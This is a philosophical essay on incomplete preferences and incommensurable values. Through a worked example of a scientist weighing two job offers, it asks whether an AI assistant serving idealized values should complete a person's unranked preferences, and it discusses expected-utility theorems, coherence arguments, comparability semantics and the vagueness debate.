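# Whether Incomplete Preferences and Incommensurable Values Should Be Completed

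## What it means to leave two options unranked

A person has a preference when she rates one thing above another from her own point of view. Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are incomplete if, for some pair, she does neither. Most of economics and decision theory assumes completeness. Many philosophers and economists object that people can leave some pairs unranked without being confused or irrational. The dispute now matters in practice because anyone who wants an AI system to act on a person's values has to decide what the system should do about the pairs she has not ranked.

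Ana, a scientist, has two job offers. One is a research post abroad (A), and the other is a duller post near her ill mother (B). She scores each post out of ten for the two things that matter to her in this choice, work and family. A gets 8 for work and 2 for family; B gets 3 for work and 6 for family. To compare the posts overall, she has to weigh work against family, and she can do that only roughly. Any weight on work from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest going to family, seems reasonable to her, and she sees no reason to prefer one weight in that range to another. These are her acceptable weights.

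At a weight of 0.4 on work, A scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 and B scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.8, so B is ahead. At 0.6, A is ahead, 5.6 to 4.2. A overtakes B at a weight of 4/9, or about 0.44, which is inside her range. If Ana prefers one post to another only when it scores higher at every weight she accepts, she prefers neither of these.

| Option | Work | Family | Total at weight 0.4 | Total at weight 0.6 | Against B |
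|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 6 | 4.8 | 4.2 | |
| A | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 | unranked |
| A, work raised to 8.5 | 8.5 | 2 | 4.6 | 5.9 | unranked |
| A, work raised to 10 | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 | preferred |

The standard definitions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out, start from one relation and build the others from it.

- *Weak preference*: Ana weakly prefers X to Y if X is at least as good as Y by her lights. In the example, X scores at least as high as Y at every acceptable weight.
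- *Strict preference*: she weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X.
- *Indifference*: she weakly prefers each to the other.
- *Gap*: she weakly prefers neither to the other.

Preferences are complete when they have no gaps, meaning that for every pair of options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Ana's preferences are incomplete because she has a gap between A and B.

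From the outside, a gap in someone's preferences looks a lot like indifference. Sweetening, which means improving one option slightly and seeing whether the person now prefers it, tells them apart. Suppose Ana's colleague Ben scores the two posts exactly as she does but puts one precise weight on work, 4/9. For him both posts come to 4.67 and he is indifferent. If A's work score rises from 8 to 8.5, perhaps because of a better laboratory, A comes to 4.89 and Ben prefers it. Any improvement to A, however small, would have had the same effect. For Ana, the improved A still loses to B by 4.8 to 4.6 when work has a weight of 0.4, and wins by 5.9 to 4.2 when the weight is 0.6. She prefers the improved A to the original, but she still can't rank either against B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at the idea in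 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce presented a version for preferences that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz used it as a test for incommensurability, meaning that neither of two options is better and they are not equally good. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the contemporary notion of incommensurability to his work. Sweetening is also the starting point of a much-disputed argument that incommensurable pairs really exist.

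A large improvement does settle Ana's choice. If A's work score is 10, A beats B at every acceptable weight. She leaves the two unranked only when A's work score is between about 5.7 and 9, preferring B below that range and A above it. She can therefore have firm preferences in many cases while leaving others unranked. The width of the unranked range depends on how far apart her acceptable weights are.

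A completion is a full ranking that keeps all of Ana's strict preferences and also ranks the pairs she left unranked. One way to get one is to pick a single weight from her range. At a weight of 0.5, A scores 5.0 and B scores 4.5, so A ranks first, but at 0.42, A scores 4.52 and B scores 4.74, so B ranks first. Both rankings keep her strict preferences, because an option that beats another at every weight she accepts also beats it at these two. The rankings therefore differ only on pairs she left unranked.

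### Choosing and preferring

Ana has to take some job. Suppose she accepts A. One tradition in economics holds that she preferred A by definition. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version of this approach, X counts as at least as good as Y whenever the person chooses X from some set that also contains Y. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this method yields a complete relation so long as there is a choice from every set. Ana's acceptance of A counts as a preference, or as indifference if she might have taken either post. No pattern of choices counts as leaving the two unranked, so the relation is complete because of how preference is defined, whether or not Ana has ranked the jobs.

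The opposing view holds that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish three meanings of "preference": a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for one over the other, and a judgment in favour of one, all things considered. Ana could be disposed to take A because she tends to answer the first letter that arrives, yet still have reached no such judgment. The judgment is what matters for what she values, and her preferences have a gap in the sense that she hasn't made one.

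Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose a three-stage model of decision that closely fits Ana's case. A person first evaluates the options on each value separately, which gives Ana her scores. She then commensurates, bringing the values into a single ordering as far as she can, and for Ana this stage stops at a range of weights. Then she decides. She can do this with an incomplete ordering if her rule doesn't require a best option, since there may not be one. The usual rule is to choose an undominated option, meaning one to which she strictly prefers no available alternative. Both A and B are undominated. Not everyone accepts that this is enough to justify a choice (the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that some positive relation has to hold between the options), but it shows how someone can act without first completing her ranking.

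A gap can sometimes be detected from behaviour, though. If Ana is also offered a third post, the sweetened A with a work score of 8.5, she rules out the original A because she prefers the sweetened version, but B stays in contention. If Ben is given the same offer, he rules out both A and B. Choice theorists have a condition that Ben satisfies and Ana does not: if two options are both choosable from a small set, then in any larger set either both remain choosable or neither does. An observer could therefore tell a gap from indifference by seeing which posts each of them would consider from several menus, but not by seeing only that Ana took A.

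### Plural values and missing facts

Philosophers often describe pairs like Ana's as incommensurable. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, remarks that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas", all concerning the lack of a common measure. The relevant sense here is Raz's, in which two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Some authors call such options "incomparable", but Chang reserves that word for options between which no positive relation holds.

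In this sense, incommensurability holds between options, and the presence of several values doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a third employer offers Ana a post with a work score of 7 and a family score of 6. A is still better for work. But the new post beats A by 6.4 to 4.4 at one end of her range and by 6.6 to 5.6 at the other, so she prefers it, even though a career and a mother differ in kind as much as before. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes the same point with fruit. A shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but the shopper's preferences determine whether the bundles are equal or unranked. On some views, two values are as different as values can be, yet every pair of options is ranked because any amount of the first value outweighs any amount of the second.

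A gap is a fact about Ana's attitudes, whereas incommensurability concerns how good the posts are. She might have a gap even though one post is in fact better for her, or she might prefer A even though the two are incommensurable. The distinction matters when deciding whether to fill a gap, because someone who believes that one post is better for Ana will think she has something left to discover.

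Ignorance of the facts can produce the same hesitation. Suppose Ana doesn't know whether the post abroad comes with its own laboratory. If it does, the work score is 10 and A wins at every acceptable weight. If it doesn't, the score is 5 and B wins at every acceptable weight. A phone call would end her hesitation, and there is no gap in her preferences over the posts as they really are. In the original case, she already knows that all four scores are correct.

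The literature often uses the parallel case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose during the Second World War between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would have been just as hard if the student had known exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. Andersson and Herlitz likewise say that consulting friends or experts won't settle whether patriotic duty matters more than a son's duty. Both arguments appeal to intuition, and a minority of philosophers reject them, holding that every such case has a ranking that we are unable to find. The intuition seems strong if the missing fact would have to be about the job or the mother, but weaker if it might be about Ana herself. Perhaps she does have an exact weight that shows in many smaller decisions, and has never worked out what it is.

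The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness. Incompleteness is *uniquely resolvable* when there is exactly one way to fill it in, typically because the person already has a complete ranking that introspection or inference would reveal. It is *multiply resolvable* when there are several ways to fill it in and nothing yet determines which will come about. It is *irresolvable* when the person can't put the considerations on the same footing at all. The entry's example is someone who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If Ana has a hidden weight, her incompleteness is uniquely resolvable. If she would settle on a weight after a month of thought, but might as easily settle on 0.42 as on 0.5, it is multiply resolvable.

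### An AI that serves idealized values

Few people want a powerful assistant to act on their current preferences, mistakes included. The natural alternative is to have it act on idealized values, or what the person would value after correcting her factual errors and reasoning mistakes and reflecting further. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes such preferences as the ones a person would have after deliberating thoroughly, in a calm mood, with all the pertinent information and no reasoning errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a well-known proposal to have an AI act on something like the idealized values of humanity as a whole.

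Correcting a factual belief can close a gap in a ranking. If it turns out that Ana's mother would happily move abroad with her, A's family score goes from 2 to 6, and A is then at least as good as B on both values and better on one. But a correction can also leave the gap open. Suppose Ana had at first given A only 1 for family because she believed the post allowed no leave for visits. B then led by 4.8 to 3.8 at a weight of 0.4, and A led by 5.2 to 4.2 at 0.6. The assistant reads the contract and finds six weeks of leave, so she revises the score to 2. This changes the margins, but B still leads at 0.4 and A at 0.6, so the pair is still unranked. Correcting Ana's beliefs about contracts or illnesses need not narrow her range of weights, because that range isn't a belief about such things.

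At that point the assistant either fills the gap or leaves it open. The common ways of building such systems fill it, usually without anyone having decided that they should. A utility function or a reward function gives each option one number, so it can't represent a gap, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that AI researchers have mostly adopted from economics the assumption that behaviour reveals values, without considering alternatives. Preference data also tend to fill the gap. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the people who supply these data generally have to pick one of two options and can't report that they find them incomparable. The paper concludes that the current alignment procedure is flawed from the start. That conclusion is too strong for its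 premise, since forced answers might be a good way to uncover a weight that Ana has but can't state, although they do harm if she has no such weight.

It is also not enough to keep the values separate and list every option that no other option matches or beats on all of them. Wang observes that such a list doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. In Ana's case, it would include both B and the version of A with a work score of 10, because B is still better for family, even though she prefers that version of A at every weight she accepts. The list therefore omits some of what she believes, though it avoids the problem with the single number, which implies more than she believes.

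Filling the gap serves Ana if it recovers a ranking that she already has, is rationally required to have, or would endorse, but it distorts her preferences if it adds some other ranking and treats it as hers.

The clause about what she already has covers the hidden weight. An assistant that correctly infers 0.5 from years of her smaller decisions has told Ana something about herself. The clause about rationality is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose a good argument shows that a rational person must have complete preferences. Ana could comply by adopting 0.42, which sends her home, or 0.5, which sends her abroad. The argument would justify having some ranking, but justifying a particular completion would also require a reason to choose that one. To satisfy the clause about endorsement, Ana has to endorse the ranking as a statement of what she cares about, which takes more than being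 content with the job she ends up in.

The words "treats it as hers" matter too. Suppose Ana is tired of deciding and asks the assistant to toss a coin. It comes up A, and the assistant accepts A for her. This doesn't distort her preferences as long as the assistant's model of her still leaves A and B unranked. Suppose instead that the assistant stores a weight of 0.5 as hers. The next week, the employer near her mother offers shorter hours, which raises B's family score to 6.5. At the stored weight, A still leads by 5.0 to 4.75, so the assistant declines the new offer on her behalf. But Ana's own weights leave A and the improved B unranked, and she would have wanted to hear about the offer.

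## The case for a complete ranking

Filling a gap serves Ana if she already has a ranking of the two posts, or if rationality requires her to have one. Some defenders of complete preferences argue that an agent who leaves options unranked can't pursue her aims consistently and will waste things she values. Others argue that nobody has gaps, so Ana must prefer one post or like them equally, even if she can't tell which. An assistant that fills the gap for the sake of consistency chooses a ranking for her, but if she already has one, the assistant should try to find it.

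### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Economists usually justify giving an agent a utility function by citing a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, such as a 70% chance of the post abroad and a 30% chance of no job. The theorem has four axioms.

- *Completeness*: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y or weakly prefers Y to X.
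- *Transitivity*: if she weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she weakly prefers X to Z.
- *Independence*: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a lottery with some chance of X, and Z otherwise, to a lottery with the same chance of Y, and Z otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z.

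An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function that gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Choosing a zero and a unit makes the function unique.

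Ben puts a weight of exactly 4/9 on work, and his utilities can be derived from how he ranks gambles. The scale runs from utility 0, for a dreadful post that scores 0 on both values, to utility 1, for the version of A with a work score of 10. Ben chooses between B for certain and a gamble that gives him the top post if he wins and the dreadful post if he loses. By his weight, the top post is worth 5.56 and B is worth 4.67, so he is indifferent when his chance of winning is 4.67/5.56, or 0.84, which is therefore the utility of B for him. If Ana evaluates gambles in the same way, the corresponding chance is 0.92 at a weight of 0.4 on work and 0.62 at a weight of 0.6. When the chance of winning is between those two figures, she ranks neither the gamble nor B above the other, so no single number is the utility of B for her.

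The difficulty doesn't depend on these scores. Suppose a utility function represented Ana's preferences. She has no preference between A and B, so the function would have to give them the same number. She also has no preference between B and the sweetened A, so those two would have to share a number as well. Then A and the sweetened A would have the same number, although she prefers the sweetened one, so no utility function can represent her preferences. A function can at most represent a completion of them, such as the one from a weight of 0.5, which ranks A above B although she does not.

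The theorem shows what completeness makes possible but gives no reason to accept it, though some other theorems derive completeness from strong forms of continuity. Ana's preferences obey transitivity and independence without being complete. In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) quote von Neumann and Morgenstern as finding it "very dubious" that completeness is an appropriate idealization. They also quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and found it hard to accept even as a standard for rational people.

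*Why you must maximize expected utility* tries to supply the missing reason by treating the axioms as conditions for steering the future in a consistent direction. The essay grants that someone whose choice at 12:01 depends on what she could have chosen at 11:59 may never fall for a money pump, a series of trades that leaves her worse off. But if her aim is to save as many lives as possible, what she could have chosen earlier seems irrelevant. This gives an agent with such an aim a good reason to judge options by their results, but it gives Ana a weaker reason to fill the gap in her preferences, because the number of lives saved already provides a complete ranking and she has no comparable measure. Her preferences do give her a direction as far as they go, towards better laboratories, more time with her mother, and any post that is better at every acceptable weight.

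The theorem alone doesn't entitle an assistant to complete Ana's preferences, because it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete. Even if rationality required completeness, the axioms would give no reason to choose one completion over another.

### Consistent prices

Yudkowsky (2017) offers a more persuasive argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, because he starts from waste. He argues that someone whose choices fit no consistent set of values gives up something she wanted and gets nothing for it.

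Yudkowsky's main example comes from a 2000 psychology experiment. Subjects read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Most were angry that Robert would even consider the question. Yudkowsky responds that the other needs also include saving lives. In his list of Robert's options, a $100,000 dialysis machine saves three people, and $10,000 spent on training nurses in hygiene saves an expected hundred. If Robert cares only about how many people he saves, and saves as many as he can, he will behave as though he had put a single price on a life, because every dollar he spends on one patient is a dollar he can't spend on another.

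Suppose a hospital has $10 million. It spends half on treatments that cost $1 million per life saved and half on a treatment that costs $5 million per life saved, so it saves six people. If there are enough patients whom it could save at $1 million each, the same money would have saved ten. An administrator who finds it offensive to put a price on a life still does so when he chooses what to fund, and here four more people die because he uses two different prices.

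Yudkowsky extends the argument to people with more than one aim, using fruit as an example to avoid emotional associations. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, which is three fewer apples and no more oranges than she started with. She gave up four apples for each orange she got, but received only two and three apples for the oranges she traded away. However much she likes oranges, she would have done better not to trade. Yudkowsky argues that if no set of relative values can explain someone's trades, then some rearrangement of those trades would have left that person with more of one fruit and no less of any other.

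He makes a similar case for the independence axiom. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is equivalent to a coin toss for the right to make the first. Someone with both preferences would pay a penny before the toss to switch to the chance of $5 million, and after winning the toss would pay another penny to switch back to the certain $1 million. She loses two cents because she has a definite preference at each stage and the two preferences conflict. Ana's problem is different because she has no preference between A and B, so she wouldn't pay to switch in either direction.

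The argument does apply to her, though, if she or her assistant settles unranked trades one at a time. Suppose the assistant can raise Ana's work score by one point by giving up 1.4 points of family. This is a small gain if work has a weight of 0.6 and a loss if it has a weight of 0.4, so she leaves the trade unranked, and the assistant accepts. Next week it can give up a point of work to gain 0.8 points of family. This is a loss at 0.6 and a small gain at 0.4, so it is also unranked, and the assistant accepts again. Her work score is now unchanged and her family score is down by 0.6. An assistant that makes thousands of small decisions for someone could cause substantial losses this way, and a fixed weight would prevent them.

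But any fixed weight would prevent it. At 0.6, the assistant accepts the first trade and refuses the second, so Ana works more and sees less of her mother. At 0.42, it does the reverse. At 0.5, it refuses both and nothing changes. All three policies are consistent and waste nothing, but they lead to different lives. The argument rules out using two weights at once but doesn't establish which weight is Ana's. Yudkowsky accepts this limit, writing that the coherence theorem doesn't specify which things to value more than others or how much to value them. He also notes that Robert might accept every option costing less than $500,000 per life and reject every option costing more than $600,000, with no options in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 would then both fit Robert's choices, and he need not have an exact figure in mind.

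The hospital example looks more decisive than it is because Robert has only one final aim. Money matters to him only as a means of saving lives, so he can find the right price by counting. When two things matter for their own sake, counting no longer settles the choice. Wang describes a real case in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for deciding how far a donated liver should travel. One rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. Each rule of this kind gives a definite answer for every organ, so each is consistent. The researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and other outcomes, and threw out the rules that did worse than some alternative on one measure and no better on any other. Many rules remained, and the researchers left the choice among them to policymakers. Wang reports that engineers similarly set a self-driving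 car's weights on safety, comfort and progress by running test scenarios, and that nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgment.

The argument therefore justifies only a working rate. The assistant may use a weight of 0.5 in all the decisions it makes by itself, so that it doesn't undo on Thursday what it did on Monday, as long as it records that the weight is its own choice. The need for consistency doesn't justify treating 0.5 as Ana's view, or turning down the improved offer near her mother without telling her. Moving from A to the improved B would not leave her with anything worse than what she gave up. The argument leaves open whether Ana could avoid waste without a fixed weight by keeping track of what she has already turned down.

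### What comparative words imply

The arguments so far start from Ana having a gap and give reasons for her not to leave it open. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue from the way comparative words work that such gaps are impossible.

Comparatives seem to have a logic that holds whatever the adjective means. If John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, then John is glofer than Fred, and anyone can see this without knowing what "glof" means. Dorr and colleagues argue that this logic includes a principle they call Comparability, which says roughly that if two things have a place on a scale, one is at least as high on it as the other. Requiring both to have a place on the scale excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the square root of two is as tall as the Eiffel Tower. The adjective must also keep one meaning throughout, since a seminar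 and a street are long in different senses.

One argument for a complete ranking relies on inferences that sound obviously right, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's." Most speakers would treat the two claims as equivalent. But if the papers could be incomparable, the first claim might be true and the second false. People don't reason this way about relations in general. Nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that your computer is part of my carburettor.

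An opponent could answer that people use "as good as" only when they presuppose that the two things are comparable, so the inference is safe in the cases where they make it. Dorr and colleagues test this with conditionals. "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down" sounds wrong when nobody knows whether Ryan has a Ferrari, because it presupposes that he does. If "as good as" presupposed comparability in the same way, then "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" should sound wrong when one paper is better written, the other is more accurate, and nobody knows whether they can be compared overall, but it sounds fine.

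A second argument is harder to dismiss, and it rests on a principle that doesn't mention comparability: if one career is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose there is a row of careers as a clarinettist, alike except that each pays $10 a year more than the one before. Somewhere in the row, a career that isn't good is followed by one that is. People who believe in incomparability think that $10 rarely settles a comparison between music and law, so they should expect some legal career to be incomparable with both of these neighbours. If that legal career is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career, which isn't. If it isn't good, the higher-paid clarinet career is better than it. Either way, the legal career is comparable with one of them.

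A believer in incomparability could say that comparisons happen to become sharp at the boundary of "good", but the same reasoning would require separate sharp boundaries for "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best". With enough of these boundaries, little room is left for incomparability.

Dorr and colleagues extend the point from value to preference. They argue that preferring tea to coffee is the same as liking tea more than coffee, and "like more" is a comparative. They add that Finnish, Irish, Mandarin and Hindi each have a natural way of expressing a preference that uses an openly comparative phrase. If Comparability holds for "like more", then everyone has complete preferences, even irrational people. Ana's report of a gap would then be a mistake, because she would have taken not knowing her preference for not having one. They suspect that almost everyone else rejects this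 conclusion.

The same reasoning implies that nobody ever has circular preferences, since "likes more" is transitive. Yet the usual view is that people sometimes have them, which is why Yudkowsky and others argue against them. Dorr and colleagues point this out and suggest that a critic would do better to attack the link between preferring and liking more, not Comparability. That might be enough for an assistant's purposes. If a preference is an all-things-considered judgment, as it was in Ana's case, she may not have made that judgment, whether or not she likes one option more.

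Others have attacked the principle about good careers. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) answers the arguments that depend on it. Ana's weights show one way the principle could fail. Suppose she counts a post as good if it scores at least 5 at every weight she accepts. A post that scores 5 for both work and family is good. A post with 8 for work and 2.5 for family is not, because it scores 4.7 at a weight of 0.4 on work. But at 0.6 it scores 5.8, ahead of the first post, so she leaves the two unranked. The principle may be tempting because it does hold whenever the second post scores below 5 at *every* weight she accepts, and "not good" can easily bring that sort of post to mind. Dorr and colleagues would resist this explanation, arguing that people don't generally hear negations in a stronger sense ("not sad" doesn't suggest "rather happy"), and yet the inference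 seems just as good with "sad" as with "good".

The best reply for anyone building an assistant is to concede Dorr and colleagues' point about the English words. "Scores at least as high at every weight Ana accepts" is a clear relation, and it leaves some pairs of options unranked. Dorr and colleagues agree that their argument doesn't show such relations to be uninteresting or theoretically unimportant. They maintain only that "better" doesn't express one. An assistant needs to know which relation Ana wants it to act on. I don't see how grammar could settle that, and they don't claim that it does.

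Even if Dorr and colleagues are right about preference as well, an assistant can learn very little from their argument about which ranking to use. The argument would justify treating "I can't rank them" as "I don't know which I prefer" and continuing to look, but not storing a weight of 0.5. Dorr and colleagues think that most apparent gaps arise because comparatives are vague, in which case it may be neither definitely true that Ana prefers A nor definitely true that she doesn't.

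### A ranking that nobody can see

On the epistemic view, hard choices are hard only because people don't know enough. Either one post is better for Ana or the two are exactly equal, and her range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6 measures her ignorance. This view fits naturally with the theory that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, so that a single cent might separate a good career from one that isn't good. According to Dorr and colleagues, Flanigan and Halstead (2018) argue that if this theory of vagueness is true, options must be comparable.

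The view can explain why Ana still hesitates after A is improved. Suppose she has a true weight and, as far as anyone can tell, it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A is better if the weight is above 4/9, which has a probability of 78%. Sweetening A by raising its work score to 8.5 increases the probability that A is better to 89%. She is still unsure, so her hesitation isn't surprising, and to an outsider it would look the same as the hesitation that a gap produces.

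It also gives the most direct support for completing idealized values. If there is a fact about which post is better, a version of Ana who had corrected all her mistakes and knew all the facts would presumably know it. Her idealized values would then have no gap here, and any gap an assistant left would reflect her current ignorance.

However, the assistant does not know the weight either, so it can only estimate it. If every weight in the range is equally likely, the average is 0.5, and A has the higher expected score. The assistant would then accept A while recording a 22% chance that B was better. This is more honest than storing 0.5 as a known fact, and it changes how the assistant behaves later. Once the shorter hours raise B's family score to 6.5, the chance that A is better drops to 63%, and an assistant that has kept track of its uncertainty has an obvious reason to tell her about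 the offer.

One problem is that the ranking can depend on the assistant's starting probabilities. Suppose it had begun with an 80% chance that Ana's weight is 0.42 and a 20% chance that it is 0.5. The average would be 0.436, and B would come out ahead by 4.69 to 4.62. If the hidden weight is a fact about Ana's psychology, her past decisions are evidence about it, and different starting probabilities should converge as the evidence comes in. If it is a boundary that nobody could ever locate, neither her decisions nor any amount of reflection would provide evidence about it. The assistant would still produce a ranking, but it would depend on the probabilities its designers happened to start with.

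## The small-improvement argument and the dispute over vagueness

On the epistemic view, Ana hesitates because she can't see which post is better for her, so an assistant should keep looking. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that in some cases there is no ranking to find. It relies on sweetening, like the test that told Ana apart from Ben, but that test concerned their attitudes and this argument concerns how good the options are. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, regards it as the strongest existing argument for incomparability. It has three premises, which for Ana's posts are these:

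1. A is neither better nor worse for Ana than B.
2. The sweetened A, with a work score of 8.5, is better for her than A.
3. The sweetened A is not better for her than B.

It follows that A and B aren't equally good either. If they were, the sweetened A would be better than B, because it is better than A (premise 2) and anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. That contradicts premise 3. Premise 1 rules out A being better or worse than B, so none of the three usual relations holds between them. The only logical principle the argument uses is this form of transitivity, which Rabinowicz (2009) treats as a conceptual truth in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*.

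Chang credits the argument to Ronald de Sousa, whose 1974 version was about preference and indifference. Joseph Raz restated it for rational judgments about value. He said two options have the "mark of incommensurability" when one can be improved without becoming better than the other, though he didn't think every incommensurable pair has it.

Resisting the conclusion requires attacking premise 1 or premise 3. The simplest objection is that Ana doesn't know whether they are true. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems to be ruled out. Someone tastes coffee and jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first jasmine, but still not better than the coffee. She has tasted everything relevant, so it is hard to see what fact about how the drinks taste *to her* she could be missing. Ana has less authority over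 which job would be better for her, so the example doesn't settle her case.

Chang therefore offers a version that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. She compares a career in law with one in philosophy as the lawyer's salary varies. Law is better at a high enough salary and worse at a low enough one. She assumes that a single dollar never takes law from worse to better. Then at some salary in between, law is neither better nor worse than philosophy. If the two were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse. But those two salaries are only a dollar apart, which contradicts the assumption, so law and philosophy aren't equally good at that salary.

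### False, or only indeterminate

The main objection is that premises 1 and 3 may fail to be true even if Ana knows everything, because "better for Ana" is vague. Vague words have borderline cases. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting his hairs wouldn't settle the matter. Each admissible way of making a vague word precise is called a sharpening. According to supervaluationism, one standard theory of vagueness, a sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

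Ana's acceptable weights fit this theory neatly, if each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 counts as one sharpening of "better for Ana". Three of them produce these rankings:

| | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.43 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | Sweetened A | Sweetened A |
| Second | Sweetened A | B | A |
| Third | A | A | B |

The sweetened A is better than A at every weight, so premise 2 is true. "A is better than B" is true at a weight of 0.5 and false at 0.4, and "A and B are equally good" is true only at 4/9, so both statements are indeterminate. The sweetened A is better than B at weights above about 0.42 and worse below that. Premises 1 and 3 are therefore both indeterminate, and no single weight makes them true together. The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish its conclusion about this pair.

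Rabinowicz points out that all this is consistent with the two options being definitely commensurable. At every weight, either A is better, B is better, or they are equally good. It is therefore true that one of the three relations holds, although none of them definitely holds.

The version with dollars can be treated the same way. At a weight of 0.4, A overtakes B when its work score passes 9. At 0.5 this happens at 7, and at 0.6 at about 5.7. So on every sharpening, some tiny improvement takes A from worse to better, and the assumption that no tiny improvement ever does this is false. It sounds true because no particular improvement does this on *every* sharpening. This could also explain why it sounds true that one hair can't make the difference between being bald and not being bald.

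Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* traces the vagueness to the rate at which one value trades off against another. In his example, Katie is choosing between an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper beach trip to Florida. If it is vague how much price counts against adventure, and some admissible rates favour Churchill while others favour Florida, it is indeterminate which trip is better for her.

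Vague rates also explain why very different options are rarely exactly equal. Equality would require an exact rate and scores that happened to balance at that rate.

### The collapsing principle

So far the objection shows only that the small-improvement argument doesn't prove its conclusion. John Broome went further and argued that if "better" is vague, no option can be definitely neither better than, nor worse than, nor exactly as good as another. He returns to the question in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, where he calls the definite cases "hard" incommensurateness and the merely indeterminate ones "soft".

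He illustrates the difference by comparing a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, those near the purple end definitely aren't, and those in between are borderline cases. Hard incommensurateness would also require a band of colours that are definitely neither redder than the orange, nor less red, nor equally red.

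Broome's collapsing principle, which he first published in the 1990s, would rule out any such band. Applied to "better", the principle is that if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then it is true that A is better than B. The rationale is that A has a stronger claim than B to be the better of the two, and that a stronger claim is enough to make it better.

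Suppose that as A's work score rises little by little, it passes through a band of scores at which A is definitely neither better than B, nor worse, nor equal. Since "better" is vague, there should be scores just above the band at which it is indeterminate whether A is better than B. At those scores B is definitely not better than A, because it wasn't better when A's score was lower. The collapsing principle then implies that A is definitely better, so those scores weren't borderline after all. The band therefore either has perfectly sharp edges, which Broome finds incredible, or doesn't exist.

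The principle is false as a general claim, as a counterexample Erik Carlson published in 2004 shows. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf has more rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, but it is neither true nor false that Alf is better than Beth.

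Luke Elson's counterexample persuaded Broome himself. Elson prefers to spend his holidays in large countries and cares about nothing else in a destination. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, while France might be better than Ireland, so by the principle France is definitely better. That could be so only if France were definitely large. But the same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely *not* large. Broome says that the example is sound, though he thinks it depends on an unusual feature of Elson's contrived standard. He mentions further counterexamples by Johan Gustafsson, which he finds less watertight but still effective. (Gustafsson, for his part, disputes Elson's.)

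Ana's weights also contain a small counterexample. If A's work score is exactly 9, A is level with B at a weight of 0.4 and ahead at every higher weight. It is false that B is better, because B is never ahead, but it isn't true that A is better, because the two are level at 0.4.

These cases count more against the principle than against Broome's conclusion. In each of them, the open question is whether one option is better than the other or equally good, and neither answer involves incommensurability. A weaker principle, which Carlson formulated and Andersson and Herlitz later defended, implies only that A is either better than B or equally good. None of these examples refutes it, and it still rules out hard incommensurateness. Broome declines to use it because he sees no reason to accept it once the original principle is rejected.

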